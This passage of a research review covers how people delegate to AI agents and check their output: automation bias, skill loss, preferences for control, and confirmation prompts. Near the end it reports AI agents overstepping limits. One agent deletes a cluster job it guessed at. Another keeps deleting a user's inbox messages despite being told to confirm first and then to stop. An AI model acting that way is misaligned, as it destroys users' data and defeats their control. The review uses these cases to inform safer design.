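Suppose the information lowers what participants expect to earn through the agent by $1. If they then demand $1 more to delegate, they are treating the risk as an ordinary cost. If they demand $2 more, something else about the risk bothers them, such as having to answer for the agent's mistakes. The experimenters could test that possibility by varying whether a mistake costs the participant money or costs a charity the same amount.

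A separate comparison would test whether delegating makes people aware of risk. One group would be required to delegate a set of accounts and see the result, while another updated the same accounts by hand. Both groups would then answer the same questions about risk and choose how to do the next set. The options should include an agent that asks before saving any changes, because evidence from the OpenClaw students suggests that many worried people would pick that over doing the work themselves. The experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in delegation from 50% to 40%.

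## Automation bias: accepting what the AI produces

Most OpenClaw students wanted a preview, but a preview can stop a bad email only if they notice what is wrong with it. Experiments with faulty AI output show how often people notice such mistakes.

### From output to acceptance

Suppose a freelancer uses an agent to prepare a client's invoice from a time sheet. The agent produces an invoice for $4,800, but the time sheet supports only $4,300. The freelancer decides how much attention to give the invoice and whether to look for errors, then sends it or corrects it. A careful check would catch the mistake.

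The freelancer can make a commission error at each step after the invoice arrives. They may glance at the layout and never think about the amount. They may check the client's address, which is right, instead of the hours. Or they may add up the hours, get $4,300 and assume the agent's total includes some valid extra charge. An omission error can happen when the agent is supposed to flag unpaid invoices and misses one. The freelancer receives no output, so they have no particular reason to start checking.

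Much of the early research on these errors came from aviation. In the late 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights that gave them opportunities to make both kinds of error, and the pilots made both.

In Skitka's flight simulation, students who felt that the automated aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. The students reported this feeling after the flights, so they may have been describing how much they had relied on the aid rather than a cause of their errors.

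In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly either alone or in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives, and pairs did no better than individuals. The second student in each pair also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, so the pairs could not give the flight their full attention. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive made no difference. Teaching students about the two errors beforehand reduced only commission errors, perhaps because a wrong directive gives people something to be suspicious of.

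### Where checking failed in code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, traced these steps in people using an AI coding agent. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it wrote code that visibly failed an automatic check, and in two it wrote defective code that passed the check. The instructions explained that passing the check did not guarantee that the code was correct.

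In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have shown a balance of $50 instead of zero. But someone who reran the example supplied with the task, or asked the agent to check its own work, could easily have missed the error.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a recorded outcome.

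| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that could reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most of the failures came from looking for evidence in the wrong place rather than from not checking. Participants did some extra checking in all but six of the tasks, and they recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they produced evidence that could reveal it. The four who recognised a defect but couldn't fix it weren't showing automation bias.

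People who left a defect in place usually didn't suspect it. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of how thoroughly people had checked were more informative, averaging 3.49 when they missed the defect and 4.14 when they caught it. People spent 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes where they caught it, although part of that difference must be time spent repairing the code.

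After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They were about as likely as before to do extra checks, but the checks more often led them to the defect. Practice and suspicion could each explain some of the improvement, since one participant said the results made them think there might be a trap in the questions.

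A visible failure may also have briefly made people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

If people relax after one success, they will probably relax a great deal with an agent that is nearly always right. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what it costs to keep people checking. Suppose a careful check takes 10 cents' worth of effort and always catches a mistake. To make checking worthwhile, the reviewer's bonus for each mistake caught has to be $2 if one output in 20 is wrong, and $100 if one in 1,000 is wrong.

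Dissanayake and colleagues had no group that wrote the code by hand, so we can't tell how many participants would have made the same mistakes without AI. Lack of skill was clearly part of the problem, because beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Some participants had also decided that a short exercise didn't deserve much effort, so the results are a less reliable guide to how people check code that matters to them.

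### Wrong answers about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI. These participants mostly had only their memories to rely on, whereas those in the coding study could run a test to find out whether the agent was wrong.

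In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers, all of them wrong. In the repeat, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 3%.

The later experiments also measured accuracy. When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without AI rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 on average, and people with AI rated theirs at 75.9.

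These figures don't describe everyday use, because Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose questions the AI would get wrong. They asked about details that people rarely write about online, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always answered incorrectly. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got most of the questions right, but all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

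The fall in accuracy is more informative than the fall in "don't know" answers. Both accuracy figures are shares of all six questions, including those people declined to answer. If the AI had only supplied wrong answers to people who would otherwise have declined, accuracy would have stayed at 27.5%. It fell by about 18 percentage points, so the AI's advice must have replaced roughly two-thirds of the correct answers people would have given without it.

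Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no obvious way to know that the researchers had picked questions the AI was likely to get wrong. Someone who is 30% sure of a turtle's colour, and thinks an AI gets most trivia right, has good reason to take the AI's answer. The experiments show that people will give up correct answers for wrong ones, but this may have been reasonable given what they knew.

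Capraro told IBM Think that people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion, whereas these participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether". The comparison is shaky because the experiments had no human adviser, and because people can move partway towards an answer when it is a number but not when it is which animal is on the front of a ship.

### What ten cents changed

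In three of the experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for declining. The table shows each result without stakes and then with them.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
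| Reminder with every question | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| Reminder, and AI answer shown automatically | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

Under these rules, people should answer only when they are more than 50% sure. Those with AI answered far too often. In the second experiment in the table, they got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got the other 76% wrong, for an average result over six questions of

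6 × 10 × (0.16 − 0.76) = −36 cents

People without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

The stakes made people rely less on the AI. When people could choose whether to consult it, those with stakes did so on about 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, the share of correct answers still doubled with stakes, from 7% to 14%.

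People with money at stake probably trusted their own memories a little more often. Some might have looked the answers up, which the researchers didn't record. But if that were the main effect of the money, accuracy should also have improved among people without AI, and in the last two experiments it didn't. The remaining gap is large, though we don't know how stakes of $10 or $1,000 would affect it.

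### Clinicians and teachers

The evidence is mixed on whether professionals, who have training and usually care about getting the answer right, do better than paid volunteers guessing about films. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and three others with experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it.

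*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a clear exception, an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
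| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little benefit from experience. But these figures don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions helping them rather than wrong ones misleading them. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have mattered, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experiences with a system strongly affect how they use it later.

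*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The tenfold increase presumably refers to odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. If clinicians were right half the time unaided, multiplying the odds by ten would make them right about 91% of the time.

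Training people in AI doesn't seem to remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that compared physicians who received faulty recommendations from a language model with physicians who received error-free ones. The physicians could choose whether to use the model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that physicians in a randomised study of this kind showed significant automation bias.

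Medical training may protect people more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training were much less likely to accept a wrong AI estimate, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If the less experienced residents accepted a wrong estimate half the time, that ratio would mean the more experienced ones did so about 8% of the time. With so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller. The residents also read written case descriptions instead of images.

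An experiment with more than 1,300 teachers suggests that people are less likely to correct an AI than a colleague, so the problem is at least partly due to automation. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that teachers were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI had made the error.

### Marketing professionals who had been warned

People also defer more to AI when its output is hard to verify, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional programming or data science experience to find faults in eight AI-generated data analyses. Participants saw a plain-language explanation of each analysis but not the code.

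Virk and Liu took several steps to make participants careful. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. The three best performers would earn a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment. Participants also had to restate the AI's method in their own words before judging it, so they couldn't skip reading it.

Participants still missed serious flaws, including some that nobody found, and they were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In another, the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most participants missed this even though seasonal demand is a basic idea in marketing.

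Many of the professionals didn't know what a good analysis would have included. Inattention is a weak explanation for these results, because they had read the analyses and had reason to be suspicious. Virk and Liu tried to help another 18 professionals by splitting each analysis into clear steps, and eight of the nine who saw the pricing task in this form noticed its flaw. Among those who also saw alternative methods for each step, only four of nine noticed it, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical.

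Everyone in the study was warned, so we can't conclude that the warning was useless. Every analysis also contained at least one flaw, so we don't know how often these professionals would have objected to a sound one. Warnings have helped in other experiments. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings reduced a biased AI's influence on people's decisions in a medical setting. In a Boston University study described by Scientific American, students warned about ChatGPT's summaries of academic sources checked them more often, but students warned about its maths did not check it more often. Some of them already trusted its maths, and others said they were short of time. A warning can persuade people to check more carefully, but the marketing professionals also needed to know what to look for.

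### Wanting control and accepting wrong output

A person can want control and still accept an AI's mistakes, because the preference for control concerns who acts or has the final say, while automation bias concerns how someone judges an output once they have it.

Someone who does a whole task by hand can't show automation bias, because there is no AI output to accept. But many people who want control don't want to do the whole task. The bargainers liked the Advisor best, and it still recommended moves. The OpenClaw students wanted to approve the email rather than write it. Both arrangements give the person an AI's output to judge, so the forms of control that people like best still leave them open to automation bias.

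Keeping control also takes much less time than checking. Clicking "send" takes a second, while checking the email against the meeting notes might take ten minutes. Someone could care a great deal about being the one who clicks "send" and still not think checking is worth ten minutes.

The overlap could be large. In the dice study, 74% of participants preferred to do the task themselves, and in the coding study, participants left 61% of silent defects unfixed. If both rates applied to one group of people facing one defect, the share who preferred to act themselves and also left the defect in place would be at least

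74% + 61% − 100% = 35%

The two rates come from different people doing different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that neither result is evidence against the other.

None of these studies measured both automation bias and the preference for doing a task oneself in the same people. Köbis and colleagues asked participants who should do the task in future, but didn't give them an agent's output to check. Zhu and colleagues recorded both preferences and what people did with the AI's offers, but didn't plant any bad offers. Dissanayake, Marcoccia, and Virk and Liu used faulty output, but didn't measure whether people would rather have done the task themselves. We therefore don't know whether people who value control check the AI's output more carefully than others. They might check more because they feel more responsible for the result, or less if having the final say makes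 them feel they have already done their part.

Interviews in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) also suggest that a wish for control could make someone rely on AI more as well as less. For people who felt that AI gave them more power to act, using it was a way of gaining control, and they kept using it even after serious errors. One of them said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Another, who used chatbots for translation in her legal practice, said that wrong results could be so believable that she struggled to tell them from correct ones.

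## What repeated use does to people's readiness to work without AI

The 74% of participants who said they would rather do a similar task themselves had handed such tasks to AI only a few times. Someone who uses an agent every working day might come to like it, or might lose the habit of working without it. We don't know whether the preference would last through daily use, because the most relevant experiments lasted a single session. They do show how using AI affects what people do in the next few minutes.

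### Losing access to AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half of them could ask a chatbot for help. The chatbot already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The experimenters then removed the chatbot, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

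Another experiment repeated this but started with three easy problems that everyone did without help. The remaining experiment used reading-comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the last three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
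| Fractions with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had lost AI help solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more problems, although the difference in the repeated fractions experiment could easily be chance (*p* = 0.24). Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as unsolved, but skipping explains only part of the gap. In the original fractions experiment, people who had lost AI solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, while the others solved about 83%.

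The original experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the group with AI who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left stronger participants in the group without AI. The repeat experiment based exclusions on problems everyone had done alone, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

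Even the smaller gap may exist because AI users missed some practice, rather than because they lost any skill at fractions. People without AI had just practised on 11 problems and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, while many people with AI had only copied answers. One of the three final problems was also identical to an earlier one, which would have helped those who had worked it out themselves. The missed practice could also explain some of the skipping, since a problem looks harder to someone who hasn't just solved several like it.

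The effect was strongest among people who used the chatbot to get answers directly. In the repeated experiment, 61% of those with AI said they mainly used it this way. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, whereas people who had mostly asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. The two groups had done about equally well on the pretest. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison can't show that taking direct answers caused the skipping. People in a hurry might ask for answers while they have the chatbot and skip problems after losing access to it, and a pretest of three easy problems might not detect that difference between the groups.

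Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds makes ordinary work feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Neither explanation is specific to AI, and Liu told Live Science that calculators could cause similar declines. The experimenters tested people right after removing the chatbot, so the effect might fade within an hour or build up over months of use.

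### Giving up on a task and preferring to do it

Persistence without AI is different from a preference for working without it. Participants in Liu's experiments could not use the chatbot for the last three problems. Those who skipped a problem preferred leaving it unsolved to solving it by hand, but we can infer little from this about what they would have done with the chatbot available. They might have been glad to use it, or they might have disliked both the chatbot and fractions. People who persist without a tool may also still prefer to use it, as an accountant might who uses software for every sum but keeps working for hours when it fails.

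To measure the preference, the experimenters would have had to offer the chatbot again at the end and count how many people turned it down.

Losing skill or practice could still affect that choice. Suppose each correct answer is worth $1 and the AI is always right. A person who solves 77% of problems alone gives up an average of 23 cents per problem by refusing help. If their success rate falls to 65%, they give up 35 cents. Someone who values working alone at 30 cents per problem would refuse help at the higher success rate and accept it at the lower one, even though their preference for working alone had not changed.

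### Using AI again for simple tasks

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let people choose whether to use AI. They ran three studies with 2,691 people, using tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a short thank-you message. In one study, 498 people each did four tasks with a chatbot available below the answer box. Participants used it on 47% of tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose AI for only 33%.

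Yu and colleagues describe this as people underestimating how much they use AI. But they asked people "how would you prefer to complete it?", so the gap is between some people's stated preferences and other people's behaviour. The gap was especially large for finding another word for "enjoy". Almost nobody said they would want AI for that, yet 54% of those who did the task used it.

People may have used the chatbot without wanting it to do the work. Yu and colleagues counted anyone who sent it at least one message, including people who were curious or only wanted to check their own answer. A chatbot directly below the answer box is also more tempting than one people have to open separately.

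People predicted that AI would save them 56 seconds per task, but when experimenters randomly assigned others to work with or without it, AI saved 7.5 seconds, too little to distinguish from zero. On the easier tasks, AI users took 10 seconds longer. But they found the work less demanding, rating their effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for people working alone. Using AI for a trivial task may therefore be reasonable for someone who would rather not think about it, even if it doesn't save time.

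The study most relevant to repeated use had 592 participants. One group had to do two tasks with AI, another had to do two tasks alone, and a third filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The questionnaire group used AI about as often as those who had started alone, so the difference came from using AI rather than from working alone making people more independent.

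Köbis and colleagues had no such comparison in the dice and tax studies, where everyone delegated before stating a preference. Yu's result is evidence against the idea that using AI generally makes people want to do their tasks themselves again. The evidence is limited because asking a chatbot for a synonym is very different from letting an agent report one's income. Most people also still chose to work alone when they could, even after the experimenters had made them use AI.

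The increase may be due to inertia. Someone who has just used a chatbot twice knows where to type and may carry on without thinking about it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their participants made the later choices right after the earlier ones. Offering the choice again the next day, in a different program, would help distinguish a brief habit from a change in preference.

### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

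People may also use AI more or less over time because they learn how good it is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 people and a simulated AI assistant. Participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, making ten decisions in each task. Each time, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and they could earn a bonus of up to £3 for good performance. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after every decision, then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

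Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to revise such an estimate. If a person believes the AI is right with probability *p*, and that belief carries as much weight as having already seen *S* answers, then after one more answer the estimate should change by

(*y* − *p*) ÷ (*S* + 1)

where *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Participants moved in the correct direction, but only about 52% as far as this rule requires.

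Suppose a user starts with the belief they would have after seeing the AI get six out of ten answers right, so *p* is 60%. If the next answer is right, the estimate should rise to 7 out of 11, or 63.6%. A user who moves only 52% as far ends up at 61.9%. After ten new answers, nine of them right, the ideal estimate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, but this user is only at about 68%.

The 52% figure depends on *S*, which Biswas and colleagues worked out by asking people what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Careless replies would make the estimated rate too low, so people may have learned somewhat faster than that.

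Participants also carried their beliefs into the next task. Those who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher tended to start the next about 3 points higher. The user in the example, who finished 7 points below the ideal estimate, would therefore start the next task about 2 points lower than someone who had updated perfectly. Some of this link could arise because generally optimistic people give high estimates in every task. But Biswas and colleagues randomised the order of the tasks, and optimism can't easily explain why the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted people's starting beliefs in the next when the analysis left out their earlier estimates.

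Biswas and colleagues hold that a rational user would judge the assistant afresh on each task. That standard seems too strict, because an assistant that is good at one task may well be better than average at others. Carrying trust over from one task to another becomes a problem when the assistant's abilities are as uneven as they were in this experiment. Users who first see it do well on pictures may trust it too much on grammar, and users who start with grammar may be slow to discover that it is good with pictures.

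People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy and their confidence in themselves affected what they delegated. When Biswas and colleagues considered both together, rating the AI 10 points more accurate was associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and being 10 points more confident in oneself with about 14% lower odds. Liu and colleagues suggest that relying on AI stops people from finding out what they can do. If so, it could lower their confidence and lead them to delegate more, but neither experiment tested that whole sequence.

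Slow learning may make early preferences last. A person who doubts the AI at first could keep doing tasks by hand long after it has become good enough to use. An observer might mistake this for a lasting wish for control.

### Acting directly or asking an agent

*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people did when they could either act themselves or ask an agent to do it. The researchers built a website for managing posts and users, and 73 undergraduates completed 16 tasks on it, such as editing a profile or deleting a post. One group had only the ordinary buttons and forms. Another also had an AI assistant that could make the changes, and a third had the same assistant and was told to rely on it as much as possible.

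Use of the assistant varied much more between students than between tasks. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how many messages they sent it. Even some students told to rely on it rarely did. They could still use the website directly, and many did.

Dizon and colleagues suggest that a stable tendency to trust machines may explain these differences, but they didn't measure trust or ask about preferences. Another possibility is that students who happened to use the buttons for the first tasks kept using them out of habit. Either trust or habit would produce large differences between students within one session. Testing the same students again a few weeks later would show whether the differences last.

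The students didn't reliably use the assistant less for riskier operations. They sent it about 0.39 messages per deletion task and 0.25 per update task. But these counts don't show how carefully the students used it, and deleting a post from a practice website probably didn't feel very dangerous. A student who needed three messages to explain one deletion would also appear to have delegated more than a student who needed one message.

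Speed can't easily explain why some students preferred the assistant. All three groups averaged between 47 and 52 seconds per task, with no reliable difference between them. Students told to rely on the assistant clicked less, about 5.7 times per task compared with 10.0 for students without the assistant. As in Yu's experiments, AI reduced effort more clearly than it saved time.

All the students did the tasks in the same order, so this experiment can't show whether students delegate more with practice. A rise or fall in delegation over the session could be due to differences between the earlier and later tasks.

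### Prior use and the wish for more automation

Surveys can include people who have used AI for months or years, but they record only stated preferences. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked 289 US adults how much of each of nine tasks, drawn from different areas of life, they would want AI to do, from none (0) to all (4). People who had already used AI for a task wanted about 0.16 points more automation of it, after the researchers accounted for differences such as trust and general attitudes to AI.

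People who worried more about losing fulfilment wanted less automation. Each extra point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with a drop of about 0.08 points in desired automation. Someone who was extremely worried would therefore want about 0.31 points less than someone who wasn't worried at all, which is nearly twice the difference associated with prior use.

It is tempting to conclude that people want more automation once they have tried it. But people choose which tasks to try it on, and this self-selection could produce the same pattern even if using AI changed nobody's mind. Suppose 50 people dislike writing emails and want an automation level of 3, while another 50 enjoy it and want a level of 1. If 40 of those who dislike it have tried AI for emails, and only 10 of those who enjoy it have, the average among people who have tried it is

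(40 × 3 + 10 × 1) ÷ 50 = 2.6

The average among everyone else is 1.4. Prior users want much more automation, although every person wants exactly what they wanted before.

The researchers adjusted for people's general attitude to AI and how often they used it, which removes some of this problem. They didn't adjust for how much people enjoyed each task, so the email example still applies. They also counted people who had never done a task as having no prior AI use for it, so some of the comparison is between people who know a task and people who don't. On the other hand, adjusting for trust could hide part of a real effect if using AI successfully leads people to trust it.

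How much people enjoy a task seems to affect whether they want it automated. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. Workers tended to want less automation of tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) and of tasks where they worried about losing their jobs (−0.22). Both correlations are modest, but researchers who don't measure enjoyment could easily mistake its effect for the effect of experience.

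The workers were positive about automation for 46.1% of tasks, meaning their average rating was above the middle of a five-point scale. Only about 6% of tasks averaged 2 or lower, so the workers weren't strongly opposed to automating most of the rest. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers were positive about only 17.1% of tasks, and several said they wanted help with tedious parts of the job but not with creating the content.

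For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a preference for human agency. But workers were asked how much collaboration the task would *need* for AI to help with it effectively, so some may have doubted the AI's ability instead of wanting to keep control.

Wanting automation doesn't always lead people to use AI. In the data Shao and colleagues examined, from December 2024 and January 2025, the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of the chatbot Claude. This weakens the simplest version of self-selection, that the keenest people always try AI first, but the share may also be low because those occupations employ few people. The data also don't show how individual workers' preferences changed after they started using AI.

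### How long the studies followed people

None of these studies measured the wish to do a task oneself in the same people before and after months of use.

| Study | How long it followed people | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 13 to 15 minutes | Problems solved and skipped without AI |
| Yu and colleagues | One session | Whether people used AI on the next tasks |
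| Biswas and colleagues | One session of 30 decisions | Beliefs about the AI and choices to delegate |
| Dizon and colleagues | One session of 16 tasks | Messages to the assistant, clicks and time |
| *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* | One survey, no follow-up | Stated preferences |
| Shao and colleagues | One survey, no follow-up | Stated preferences |

Studies of emotional uses of AI have followed people for longer. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) returns to participants a year after a five-week experiment on social and emotional conversations with AI, partly because that experiment found no measurable rise in self-reported dependence. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing feelings with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. The researchers added a month-long experiment, partly because a choice made right after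 a conversation might reflect only that conversation. But people's choice between confiding in an AI and confiding in another person doesn't show whether they would rather do a task alone.

Liu told Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) that researchers would need to follow the same people for a long time to learn how small amounts of offloading affect lasting ability. A study of preferences could randomly give some office workers an agent immediately and others the same agent six months later. Every month, the researchers would offer both groups a few tasks to do alone or delegate, with different payments for each option, and test how well they worked without help. Tracking changes in how users answer an agent's permission requests would also help, although approving an action isn't the same as wanting to delegate the task.

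The group that starts later matters because AI is improving quickly. If people delegate more after six months, they may have lost interest in doing the work themselves, or the agent may have become better. Researchers could keep one version of the agent unchanged for the monthly tests and, before each choice, ask people how well they expect it to perform. If people ask for less money to delegate to that version but don't expect better results, their wish to do the task themselves has probably weakened.

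## Friction before the AI acts

The OpenClaw students wanted a chance to stop the email before it went out. Designers can add friction at that point or much earlier, while someone is still deciding whether to use an agent. The table applies seven designs to the same email.

| Design | What the user sees | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Option not to delegate | "Write it myself" beside "Let the agent write it" | People delegate because they have no alternative |
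| Doing it oneself as the default | An empty draft, with the agent one click away | People delegate without really deciding to |
| Explicit instructions | A form asking for the recipient, the question and anything to leave out | The agent has to guess, and the user can disown the result |
| Action preview | The finished email with its recipient and attachments | Users can't judge an action they haven't seen |
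| Confirmation request | "Send" and "Cancel" buttons | The agent acts without authorisation |
| Permissions by type of action | Settings such as "search files: allow; send email: ask; delete files: never" | A single setting is too loose for some actions and too strict for others |
| Veto window | "Sending in 30 seconds" and a cancel button | Work stops while the agent waits for approval |

### Doing it oneself as the default

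Köbis and colleagues suggest that people should always have the option not to delegate, and that this option could be the default. Their aim is to reduce dishonesty, not to catch an agent's mistakes. They tested the option in study 2, where about half of participants chose not to delegate to the machine, but they don't describe testing it as the default.

The option alone could make a large difference. About 85% of people who instructed the machine with the profit dial cheated, compared with about 5% of those who had to report for themselves. If half of participants decline the machine and then behave like the people who never had one, the overall share who cheat is

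0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 5% = 45%

People who chose to delegate cheated about as often as people who had to, so there is no sign that would-be cheats chose not to delegate and lied by hand, which would make the preceding claim wrong.

Making "report myself" the default might have a larger effect, because some people keep whatever option they start with. If the default raised the share of people who report for themselves to 70%, cheating would fall to 29%. Experimenters could measure the effect by preselecting "report myself" for a random half of participants and "use the machine" for the rest. They should also vary the length of the task, because delegating ten die rolls saves hardly any time.

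The main argument for this default is that 74% of people in later studies said they would rather do the task themselves, but only about half chose to in study 2, where the choice had consequences.

### Explicit instructions

Explicit instructions make it harder to disown what an agent does. People in the dice task cheated far less when they had to write out rules than when they set a dial. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that let users claim not to know how a machine will interpret their input.

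Vague instructions also cause trouble for honest users. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from incidents with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to someone else. A form asking for the job's number would have removed the guesswork, but Anthropic doesn't report testing whether more detailed instructions prevent such incidents.

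An agent can also fail to follow an instruction to ask before acting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. To enforce a rule like hers, separate software has to block the action until the user approves it.

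### When a confirmation is worthwhile

A confirmation request interrupts the user, so it should prevent more harm than it causes. The earlier rule for checking, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, also applies here, but *p* is now the chance that the user would reject the action if they understood it, *d* is the chance that they would notice the problem at the prompt, *L* is the loss, and *c* is the burden of the interruption. Pochampally and colleagues cite a similar argument by the computer scientist Horvitz, that agents should weigh the expected harm of acting against the burden of asking.

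As an illustration, suppose a bad action loses the user $200 and an interruption costs $0.30, which is 27 seconds of time worth $40 an hour. If the user would reject 1% of actions, the prompt pays when

0.01 × *d* × $200 > $0.30

so *d* has to be above 15%. If the user would reject only 0.1% of actions, no prompt pays, because even someone who notices every problem saves an average of 20 cents per prompt. The size of the loss matters just as much. If a bad action loses $20,000, a 0.1% chance justifies a prompt even when the user notices only 2% of problems.

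The rule treats each prompt separately, but the chance of noticing a problem depends partly on how many prompts the user has already seen.

### Approval fatigue

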